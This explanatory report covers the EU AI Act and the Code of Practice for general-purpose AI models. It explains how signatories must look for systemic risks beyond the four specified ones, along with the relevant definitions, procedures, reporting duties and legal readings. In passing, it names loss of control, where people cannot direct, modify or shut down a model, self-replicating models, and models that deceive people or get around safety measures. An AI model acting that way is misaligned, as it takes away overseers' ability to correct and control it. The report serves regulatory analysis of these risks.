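# How the EU Code of Practice identifies systemic AI risks beyond its four named ones

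## The law and the Code behind the duty

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the models used in those products and puts extra duties on companies that supply the most capable models. These companies must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which the Act defines and illustrates with examples but does not list exhaustively.

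On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models to help companies meet these duties. The Code's Safety and Security Chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Chapter gives characteristics for recognising them. The limits of this second duty are unclear. A company could search seriously for dangers that nobody has yet named, or treat the search as a formality once it has dealt with the four. How much choice it has depends partly on the law on which the Code is based.

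### Which models fall under the duty

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A model is the trained program, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI has built on top of its models, and a bank's helpdesk assistant may well run on the same ones. In the Act, the value chain runs from the developer through the firms that build on its model to the people affected.

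Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an AI model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total number used in training is the usual measure of the computing that went into a model. Providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of these duties.

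They cannot avoid the tier above, which covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out two ways a model can fall into that tier. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models of this kind. This definition sets the threshold relative to the best models of the time, without specifying a skill or test score, so the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better model.

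Capabilities are hard to establish before a model is finished, and some become apparent only after release. The Act therefore adds training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's rough test. Developers allocate their computing well in advance, so they usually know beforehand that a model will cross the threshold. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the relevant passage in the Act's preamble, the provider should notify the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these companies) within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. As the consultancy EY (2025) explains, the provider may still argue that its model, though highly capable, poses no systemic risk because of its specific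 characteristics, and the Commission then decides whether to accept the argument.

The second route is designation. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Under the Annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This route matters for harms that depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is, because a popular model that trails the frontier and stays below the compute threshold enters the procedure only if the Commission designates it.

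Article 51 requires the Commission to amend these thresholds when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make them out of date.

### What the law counts as a systemic risk

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 3(65) sets several conditions for a risk to be systemic. One is that it must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", so it has to come from what the most advanced models can do. A failure in a developer's payroll software is not a systemic risk just because the developer also sells a frontier model.

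The definition also includes "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact can come from the models' reach, meaning how widely firms and people use them, or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The last of these categories is very broad. The effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for harm to happen before taking the risk seriously.

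Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". If a model has a dangerous ability or a hidden flaw, every product built on it may have the same problem, and the developer may not know of most of those products. Commentators interpret the conditions in this definition differently, and a strict reading of "specific to" would exclude many risks that a loose reading would include.

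Examples of systemic risks appear in the preamble, whose recitals explain the articles of an EU law but are not themselves binding. The European Commission's *Recital 110* begins with broad kinds of harm, including major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The list opens with the words "include, but are not limited to", so the law can also cover risks that the recital omits.

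A more specific list follows, which the recital attributes to international work on the subject:

- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control when a model departs from what people intended;
- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- the effects of interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
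- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and loss of privacy, where these threaten democratic values and human rights;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community.

According to the recital, such risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life. The model's autonomy, its access to tools, the way a company releases it and the ease of removing its guardrails also affect these risks. So do reliability and fairness, which are not dangerous capabilities in the ordinary sense.

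### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes four duties on the provider of an upper-tier model. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level. It must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

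The search for new kinds of risk rests on the second of these duties, in Article 55(1), point (b), which covers systemic risks, and their sources, that may stem from a model's development, placing on the market or use. The point neither lists specific risks nor refers to a list. If a model posed another risk that fits Article 3(65), a provider that had assessed only weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation would therefore have to explain the omission under the Act itself. Providers also cannot easily avoid the duty by keeping a model in-house. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a provider integrates into its own systems for purely internal processes, but the exception does not extend to models with systemic risk.

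### The Code and the four specified risks

Article 55 leaves open how a company should do this, and the Code sets out one way. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security Chapter concerns only those in the upper tier. When that chapter appeared, its chairs wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, that they had in mind models such as OpenAI's o3.

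A signatory commits to a cycle of identifying its model's systemic risks, analysing how likely and severe they are, deciding whether they are acceptable, and adding safeguards where they are not. Before release, it must send the AI Office a Model Report documenting the results, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The later steps depend on the first, because a signatory does not test for or mitigate a risk it has not identified.

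For that first step Measure 2.1 of the Code combines a structured search for further systemic risks with a short list that needs no search. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the items on the short list as risks that providers must always assess. They are the specified systemic risks, and Appendix 1.4 of the Code describes them in roughly these terms:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** arise where a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such materials, or makes the attack or an accident much worse.
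- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence** covers help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation** means the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions.

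The four named risks cover a fair part of the legislator's list in recital 110. Weapons and hacking correspond almost directly to items on that list. Loss of control covers misalignment and self-replication, and manipulation overlaps with disinformation. Discrimination, privacy, major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and chain reactions are not named separately, although a cyberattack, for example, could lead to several of them. A signatory looking for further systemic risks therefore has a starting point in the recital. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) shows that the Code also calls for a list across broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to societal well-being.

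Even the recital omits some candidate risks, such as the concentration of economic or political power, mass unemployment, and a general dependence on AI. Its references to economic security and democratic processes might cover them if read broadly, but someone would have to argue for that reading.

### What signing the Code changes

Signing is voluntary, and the law firm Paul, Weiss stresses in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own. The binding text is Article 55, and a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with it. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty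 than other companies will have.

The Code itself acknowledges that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give a company that follows it a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities would start by assuming the company has complied with whatever the standard covers. The Code carries no such presumption, so a signatory could in principle follow every step of its procedure and still be accused of missing a systemic risk it should have seen.

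Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that probably have no model near the compute threshold, so the Safety and Security Chapter has little practical effect on them. The page separately lists xAI as having signed only that chapter. xAI is therefore in the same position as the full signatories on identifying systemic risks, but it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

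Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. A non-signatory with a model in the upper tier still has the same four duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It does not have to use the Code's four specified risks or its characteristics. It can work directly from the definition in Article 3(65), which may produce a longer or shorter list of risks than a signatory's.

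### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, which include requesting information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls, began on 2 August 2026. During the first year, companies had to identify systemic risks, but the AI Office could not yet compel them to show how they had done it. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

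The EU amended the Act days before the enforcement powers began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models. The amending text leaves unchanged the definitions in Article 3(63) to (65), the classification rules in Article 51 and the duties in Article 55.

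The Omnibus replaced one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6). The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. Instead, it publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The reason given in recital 41 of the Omnibus is that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

Another amendment, outside Chapter V, may matter more in practice. It gives the AI Office exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. The office has the same competence over AI systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU supervises under separate rules. A model's effects on society usually appear in the products people use, and the AI Office, which receives the Model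 Report, now also supervises many of the most popular products.

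## How a provider must look for further risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code contains the duty to search, and the European Commission publishes the official text on its page about the Code. Point (2) of the measure is a single line, under which signatories identify the four specified systemic risks. For everything else, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a procedure under point (1). A signatory must:

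- (a) compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic;
- (b) analyse relevant characteristics of those risks, such as their nature and sources;
- (c) identify, on the basis of that analysis, the systemic risks stemming from the model.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls the four specified risks a "mandatory floor". Even if a signatory argues that its model is bad at hacking, it must analyse the risk of cyber offence before it may conclude that the risk is acceptable. But it can decide at step (c) that a candidate such as harm to public mental health is not a systemic risk, and it then has to do none of the later work on that candidate.

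### Compiling the list

The list starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the interests in Article 3(65) of the AI Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any harm that could meet the legal definition therefore falls under at least one type. The appendix then gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list:

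- major accidents, and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure;
- risks to public mental health, the environment and non-human welfare;
- risks to freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data;
- risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power;
- risks from illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

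Unlike recital 110, the appendix names the concentration of power and risks to the environment and public mental health. It does not name mass unemployment or a general dependence on AI, although a signatory could cover them under economic security or public mental health.

The Code says that signatories "will draw upon" the examples. Throughout the Code, "signatories will" marks a commitment, so a company cannot ignore the examples, but drawing upon an example requires less than assessing it. On a strict reading, the company must list every example that could apply to the model and can remove one only after analysis. On a looser reading, the examples are prompts, and a company that reads them all but lists only three has met its commitment. The threshold for listing a risk supports the strict reading. A risk belongs on the list if it "could" stem from the model and be systemic, so doubts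 about its likelihood should wait for the later steps.

Measure 2.1 starts from types of harm and brings in capabilities only at step (b), although Gardhouse and colleagues describe the search as starting from the model's capabilities and how they are likely to show up in use. The order matters because a team that began with capabilities would probably find the risks it already had tests for, such as those in biology and hacking. Starting with economic security or public mental health requires a team to ask how its model could harm them, even if it has never measured anything of the kind.

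### The information a signatory must use

Signatories must take three bodies of information into account when they compile the list:

- **Model-independent information** is data and research that does not concern one particular model. Measure 3.1 suggests web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews or panels, and surveys or consultations with lay people, including vulnerable groups.
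- **Information about the model and similar models** includes the results of post-market monitoring, which is the signatory's monitoring of a model after release. It also includes serious incidents and near misses, meaning situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.
- **Information from official and endorsed bodies** comes from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises it, and other initiatives that the office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code's example of such an initiative is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

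Measure 3.1 connects its methods with "and/or", so a signatory may choose among them. It could rely on desk research and never interview a teacher, a doctor or a user. The measure also fits the search poorly, because it is mainly used later, to analyse risks that the signatory has already identified. It calls for breadth and depth "appropriate for the systemic risk", but at step (a) the signatory does not yet know which systemic risks it has, so it has no standard for how far to look.

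Post-market monitoring may be a richer source. Samwald and colleagues list several methods in Measure 3.5, including end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with affected groups, monitoring of public forums and social media, and privacy-preserving analysis of a model's inputs and outputs. A signatory that builds its own model into a product must monitor the model there as well. The maker of a popular chatbot could therefore notice a change in how people use it, or in how they feel afterwards, well before an outside researcher could publish on it.

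Measure 9.1 directs signatories to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and downstream firms to report incidents. The reporting rules cover deaths, serious harm to mental or physical health, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. These categories are much broader than the four specified risks. The duty extends to similar models, so an incident involving a competitor's product can add a risk to a signatory's list of candidates. However, incident reports are built around events. They record start and end dates, a victim or affected group, and a chain of causes, and a diffuse harm may have none of these in a recordable form.

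The AI Office can oblige every signatory to take relevant information about a neglected risk into account by publishing it, without amending the Code. Signatories may still reject the candidate risk. The office must first notice the risk, and the Chapter's chairs and vice-chairs doubted that it was equipped to do so. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development, and they called for a dedicated foresight unit.

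### Deciding which candidates are systemic

At step (b), a signatory examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 lists the essential and contributing characteristics the signatory uses to examine a risk's nature, and Appendix 1.3 gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources. Fourteen are capabilities, such as persuading people or operating autonomously. Ten are propensities, or tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. The other thirteen concern a model's affordances, such as its access to tools, and the setting in which people use it, including the number of end-users and the vulnerability of the social environment. CSET points out that providers therefore have to look beyond a model's capabilities, for example to how often it hallucinates and how closely people oversee it.

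This breadth partly answers a criticism in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which argues that EU law overlooks multi-agent interactions, discrimination at scale and large-scale hallucinations. The Code's appendices list discrimination as an example of a risk and the other two as sources of risk, so a signatory that follows the procedure will at least come across all three. The paper's main criticism still applies, because step (c) uses the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Hacker et al. see no reason why discrimination or hallucination should count as systemic only when such a model causes it.

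Step (c) is also the least detailed part of the procedure. The signatory identifies the systemic risks "based on point (b)", with no scoring method, minimum number of contributing characteristics or outside review. Suppose a company puts emotional dependence on chatbots on its list after reading about several incidents. It traces the problem to its model's tendency to flatter users and the number of people who use it daily. The company could conclude that much weaker models create the same dependence, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Another company with the same evidence could conclude that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because a more capable model holds people's attention better and remembers more about them.

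Under recital (g) of the Code, signatories recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too scarce or poor for a complete assessment. They also accept that they should extrapolate current adoption rates and research trajectories when they identify risks. A company with a fast-growing chatbot should therefore consider how many people will soon depend on it, and the lack of a conclusive study is not a good reason to drop a candidate risk. Adoption rates help less with the question of specificity, because user growth does not show that the harm comes from a model's most advanced capabilities. Research trajectories might show this, if the harm seemed likely to grow as models improved.

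Recital (i) calls for purposive interpretation, which here means reading each measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It cites the rapid pace of AI development as a reason. When in doubt about Appendix 1, signatories should interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The Code's aim favours including a doubtful risk, particularly a severe one, but the definition still contains the condition that caused the doubt. The drafters leaned towards a narrow scope on this point. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

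*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it, and step (c) illustrates this well. The recitals make it hard to defend a careless or cynical rejection, but they do not settle the case of the two companies above, which could both have acted in good faith.

### What identification sets in motion

Once a signatory has identified a further systemic risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to develop scenarios in which the risk might occur. For emotional dependence, one scenario might involve a companion app that another firm builds on the model and markets to lonely teenagers. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate".

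The analysis that follows is the same for further and specified risks. The signatory gathers more information, evaluates the model, models how harm could come about, estimates its probability and severity, and monitors the model after release. The evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Estimates may be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical", so signatories can assess harms that nobody can yet quantify.

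Appendix 3 treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A relevant PhD or three years' work in the field is an indication of this expertise, and equivalent experience is acceptable where a field is new. Independent external evaluators must also test the model for each risk, unless the model is at least as safe, with regard to that risk, as one that has already been through the process, or an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, which is more likely for a novel risk than for hacking, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty.

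Identifying a further risk therefore creates much more work for a provider than rejecting one, which takes almost none. A company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to be strict at step (c), and the Code offers no reward for finding more risks.

The Code treats specified and further risks differently mainly in Commitment 4, where the signatory decides whether each risk is acceptable. For a specified risk, it must define "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above what the model has reached. For a further risk, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This makes sense for harms that depend mainly on who uses a model and how widely. For example, no test score marks the point at which a model threatens public mental health, so a company might instead set a limit on the share of users who show signs of dependence.

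The exception also affects the Safety and Security Framework, a standing document in which each signatory describes how it manages systemic risks across its models. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to outline the safeguards for each tier and to estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Neither requirement applies to a risk without tiers, so the AI Office gets less warning about it. The signatory must still justify its chosen criteria in the Framework, apply a safety margin, and judge whether each risk and the model's overall systemic risk are acceptable.

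If a further risk is unacceptable, the consequences for the signatory are as serious as they would be for a specified risk. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Until then, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the process starting with risk identification. In Measure 5.1, Samwald and colleagues suggest safeguards such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and widening access in stages. These are better suited to stopping a dangerous request than to preventing harm that arises from millions of harmless ones, though signatories may choose other measures.

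### What happens to rejected candidates

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe how the signatory identified risks under point (1), so a signatory that never searched for them would have to admit this or give a false description. No other part of the report deals specifically with the search for further risks.

Measure 7.3 requires the report to contain the results of the identification and "any information relevant to understanding them". It does not expressly require the list from step (a), or reasons for leaving a candidate out. The AI Office could argue that nobody can understand a short list of identified risks without knowing what the signatory rejected. A signatory could reply that the description of its process is enough.

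More detail should exist inside the company. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, so that they can demonstrate adherence to the Code if the AI Office asks. The Code defines risk assessment to include identification, so rejecting a serious candidate, such as the concentration of power, should count as a key decision. Signatories need not keep these records in one place and may compile them after a request. The AI Office therefore has to ask for them, which it is more likely to do if the Model Report has given it some reason for suspicion.

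The Model Report is normally due by the time the model is released. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late and send an interim version in the meantime. The interim version must explain why the identified risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it need not describe the identification process. A model could therefore be in use for three weeks before the office learns how its developer looked for further risks.

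The public learns even less, because under Measure 10.2 signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A published summary of a Model Report includes a high-level description of the assessment's results and the safeguards. It does not have to mention risks the company considered and rejected, so an outside expert often cannot tell whether the company ever thought of a particular risk. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that a group of members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing elements on public transparency to be removed at the last minute.

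### When the search begins again

Signatories must complete the full process, including risk identification, at least before they place a model on the market. Afterwards, Measure 7.6 requires them to repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's acceptability. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and new evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, such as evidence of a risk the signatory overlooked.

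For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the Model Report at least every six months. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for each identified risk. A chatbot that stayed the same while its audience grew tenfold could therefore go without the scheduled update. Growth on that scale should count as a material change in use and trigger a repeat anyway, but only if the signatory notices it and considers it material. In every repeat, the signatory may reuse any parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate, which could include an old list of candidate risks.

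### What the Code leaves to the signatory

The signatory decides how widely to search, whom to consult, how to weigh the characteristics, how to word each candidate risk and how much to write about the candidates it rejects. "Concentration of power" is so broad that a team could drop it after only a general discussion. A narrower candidate, such as a government using the model to replace officials who might refuse unlawful orders, is easier to analyse and harder to dismiss. The Code requires detailed scenarios only for risks that the signatory has already identified as systemic, and by then it may have rejected the vaguely worded candidates.

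The word "appropriate" often sets the limit on this discretion. The Code's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means what providers of such models accept as the best way to do it. Companies that have barely begun to search for further risks are therefore helping to set the standard for their own searches. Paul, Weiss found that the final Code had cut detail on what risk assessment frameworks should contain and put more weight on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping for a consensus to emerge from the market. A Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, exists to help signatories apply the Code coherently and would be an obvious place to agree on a common method.

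METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a framework text that companies can borrow from. In its "risk enumeration" step, the developer states that it reviews the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 and gives some of the same examples, such as non-human welfare and economic security. A signatory could adopt the passage almost unchanged, since a Framework needs only a high-level description of its processes. The AI Office would still have to find out who carries out the review and what would make them add a risk to the list.

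## The characteristics that make a risk systemic

A signatory uses the nine characteristics in Appendix 1.2 of the Code to decide which risks on its list are systemic. Three are "essential" and repeat the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The other six are "contributing", and two of these, dependence on capability and dependence on reach, follow recital 110 of the Act. The remaining four, which include speed and irreversibility, resemble ideas from the study of financial crises.

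### The essential characteristics

A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. If only the newest models could run a fraud against a bank for months without human help, that risk would clearly qualify. Few real candidates are so clear, and many of the hard cases depend on what "specific to" means.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. Neither the Act nor the Code defines "significant" by a sum of money or a number of people. In *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Karathanasis argues that "high-impact" and "significant impact" are unclear and partly redundant, and that using both can cause confusion about where a risk comes from and how far its effects on the internal market extend.

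The word "market" is also ambiguous. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, so serious damage to those rights can count. Article 3(65) supports this reading by allowing the market impact to be "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, because it still seems to require a separate effect on the market. They reject a narrow reading, in which only economic or commercial effects count. The narrow reading would fit the Act's legal basis, the treaty article under which the Union harmonises rules for its internal market. But it might exclude a model that treated an ethnic minority unfairly in millions of small decisions, because much of the harm would never show up in market figures.

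The Code gives some support to the broad reading. Its examples include risks to freedom of expression and non-human welfare, which would be out of place if teams were meant to look only for commercial losses.

Finally, the impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. For instance, if a model rates women's job applications lower than men's, the same bias could appear in recruitment software, a careers website and a staffing agency's chatbot, all built by different firms. Hacker and colleagues call this "vertical" diffusion, from a model into the services that other firms build with it. The provision requires only that the impact can spread this way, so if other firms were building on the same model, a provider could hardly dismiss a harm because it had so far appeared only in the provider's own chatbot.

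### The contributing characteristics

Samwald and colleagues define each of the six contributing characteristics in about a line. The examples here do not come from the Code.

- **Capability-dependent:** the risk grows with a model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier. A government that spies on its citizens could learn more from intercepted messages with a model that is better at connecting scattered facts.
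- **Reach-dependent:** the risk grows with a model's reach. One employer with a biased screening tool harms its own applicants, but if most employers use the same model, a rejected applicant has nowhere else to go.
- **High velocity:** the risk can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond. Trading agents built on one model might all sell the same shares within minutes.
- **Compounding or cascading:** the risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction. False reports about one bank could start a run on its deposits and then on those of other banks.
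- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** the risk creates lasting changes that are permanent or would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. Nobody can make a published medical record secret again.
- **Asymmetric impact:** a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm. One person with a model could file enough plausible claims to overwhelm a small country's courts.

Speed and irreversibility can contribute to making a risk systemic, but neither is required. For example, harmful manipulation is one of the four risks the drafters selected in light of Appendix 1.2, yet it could work slowly, over many conversations, and people can sometimes change their minds back. The two features are also not enough to make a risk systemic. A small program built only for trading might crash a market in minutes and ruin investors permanently, but this risk is not systemic in the Act's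 sense because the program is not a general-purpose model.

The Code sets no weights or thresholds for the six characteristics, and no minimum number that a risk must have. It does not define how quickly a risk must materialise to have high velocity, or how many count as "a small number of actors". One signatory could therefore require four of the six characteristics before it calls a risk systemic, while another requires only one.

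The law favours reading the six "contributing" characteristics as evidence of whether a risk has the three essential ones, though they could also be read as further requirements. A risk that cascades, for example, is more likely to have a significant impact on the market. Article 3(65) does not require a risk to be fast or irreversible, and a voluntary code cannot add conditions to a statutory definition. A signatory would therefore be on weak ground if it rejected a risk solely because it was slow, provided that the risk had all three essential characteristics.

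Even as evidence, the six characteristics do not apply equally to every kind of harm. A harm that builds up slowly over millions of conversations will usually score lower on velocity and asymmetry than a sudden event with an identifiable trigger.

### Three readings of "specific to"

Legal commentary on these provisions is still new. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) describes a joint project with the University of Cambridge, which it calls the first scholarly commentary devoted entirely to the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to its general editor, Christoph Winter, many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", and the contributors try to set out the best arguments on each side. The Commentary began with Chapter V of the Act. Systemic risk is defined in Chapter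 I, but anyone who comments on Chapter V's classification rules, in Article 51, has to address that definition. Hacker and colleagues discuss the phrase "specific to" directly, and two of the three readings below closely follow theirs.

On the **exclusive reading**, a risk is specific to frontier capabilities only if it would not exist without them. This is close to the everyday sense of "specific", since a disease specific to cattle does not occur in sheep. This reading would also be the most convenient for a provider with a long list of candidate risks, because it would shorten the list.

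However, the exclusive reading leads to absurd results. People made chemical weapons and broke into computer networks long before language models existed, and Hacker and colleagues point out that older models can also assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism to some extent. This reading would therefore remove chemical weapons and cyber offence from the category of systemic risk, although the Code names both. It would also remove manipulation, leaving perhaps only some forms of loss of control.

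A defender of this reading could answer that the Code's categories are too broad. A chemical attack is an old danger, but an attack by somebody with no scientific training, with a model guiding every step, might be possible only with a frontier model. Chemical weapons would then qualify, but the result would depend on how the signatory words each risk, since almost any risk is exclusive to frontier models under a narrow enough description and almost none is under a broad one.

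On the **increase reading**, a risk is specific to frontier capabilities if they make it significantly greater than it would be with less advanced models. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so Hacker and colleagues reason that the *level* of a risk can be specific to the frontier even when the type of harm is familiar. Recital 110 also supports this reading, since it treats systemic risk as increasing with capabilities.

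The Code's wording also suggests that the danger need not be entirely new, because it describes risks in comparative terms. Its descriptions of chemical weapons and cyber offence refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" and to significantly increasing the impact an attacker can achieve. Harmful manipulation includes "significantly enhancing" the means of persuasion and deception.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the increase reading prevails, although they would have preferred a more open one. Their preference is understandable, because the increase reading excludes harms that are severe but roughly equal across models. If a frontier model and an ordinary one discriminate to the same extent, neither poses a systemic risk of discrimination, however much harm they do.

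It also requires a baseline, and the Code doesn't give one for risk identification. A signatory could compare its model with the previous generation, with the best model below the frontier, or with a search engine and a library. The increase looks larger when the baseline is a search engine and a library, and could disappear when it is a close competitor. Nobody has defined how large a "significant" increase is either.

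A systemic risk comes from the model's capabilities rather than from how somebody deploys it, which is roughly how *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) interprets the AI Act. The paper contrasts systemic risk with the Act's separate category of high-risk systems, which depends on particular uses. A tool that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of its purpose, while the model underneath may pose systemic risks before anybody deploys it, for example by becoming able to deceive people or get around safety measures.

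Hacker and colleagues consider a broader version, in which the most advanced models must have the capability but other models may have it too. The ability to produce text would then be enough, so hallucination and large-scale discrimination could qualify as systemic risks. They reject this version for three reasons: the Code lists narrower capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks; the Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are distinctive of the most advanced models; and Article 51 ties those capabilities to benchmarks and computing power.

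The argument from the Code is weaker than the other two. Its list of capabilities includes hacking and weapons, but also using tools and processing several kinds of input, such as text and images, which many models below the frontier can do. The generous version also makes "capability-dependent" useful as a separate contributing characteristic, whereas on the increase reading it adds nothing, because every risk that passes the essential test is already capability-dependent.

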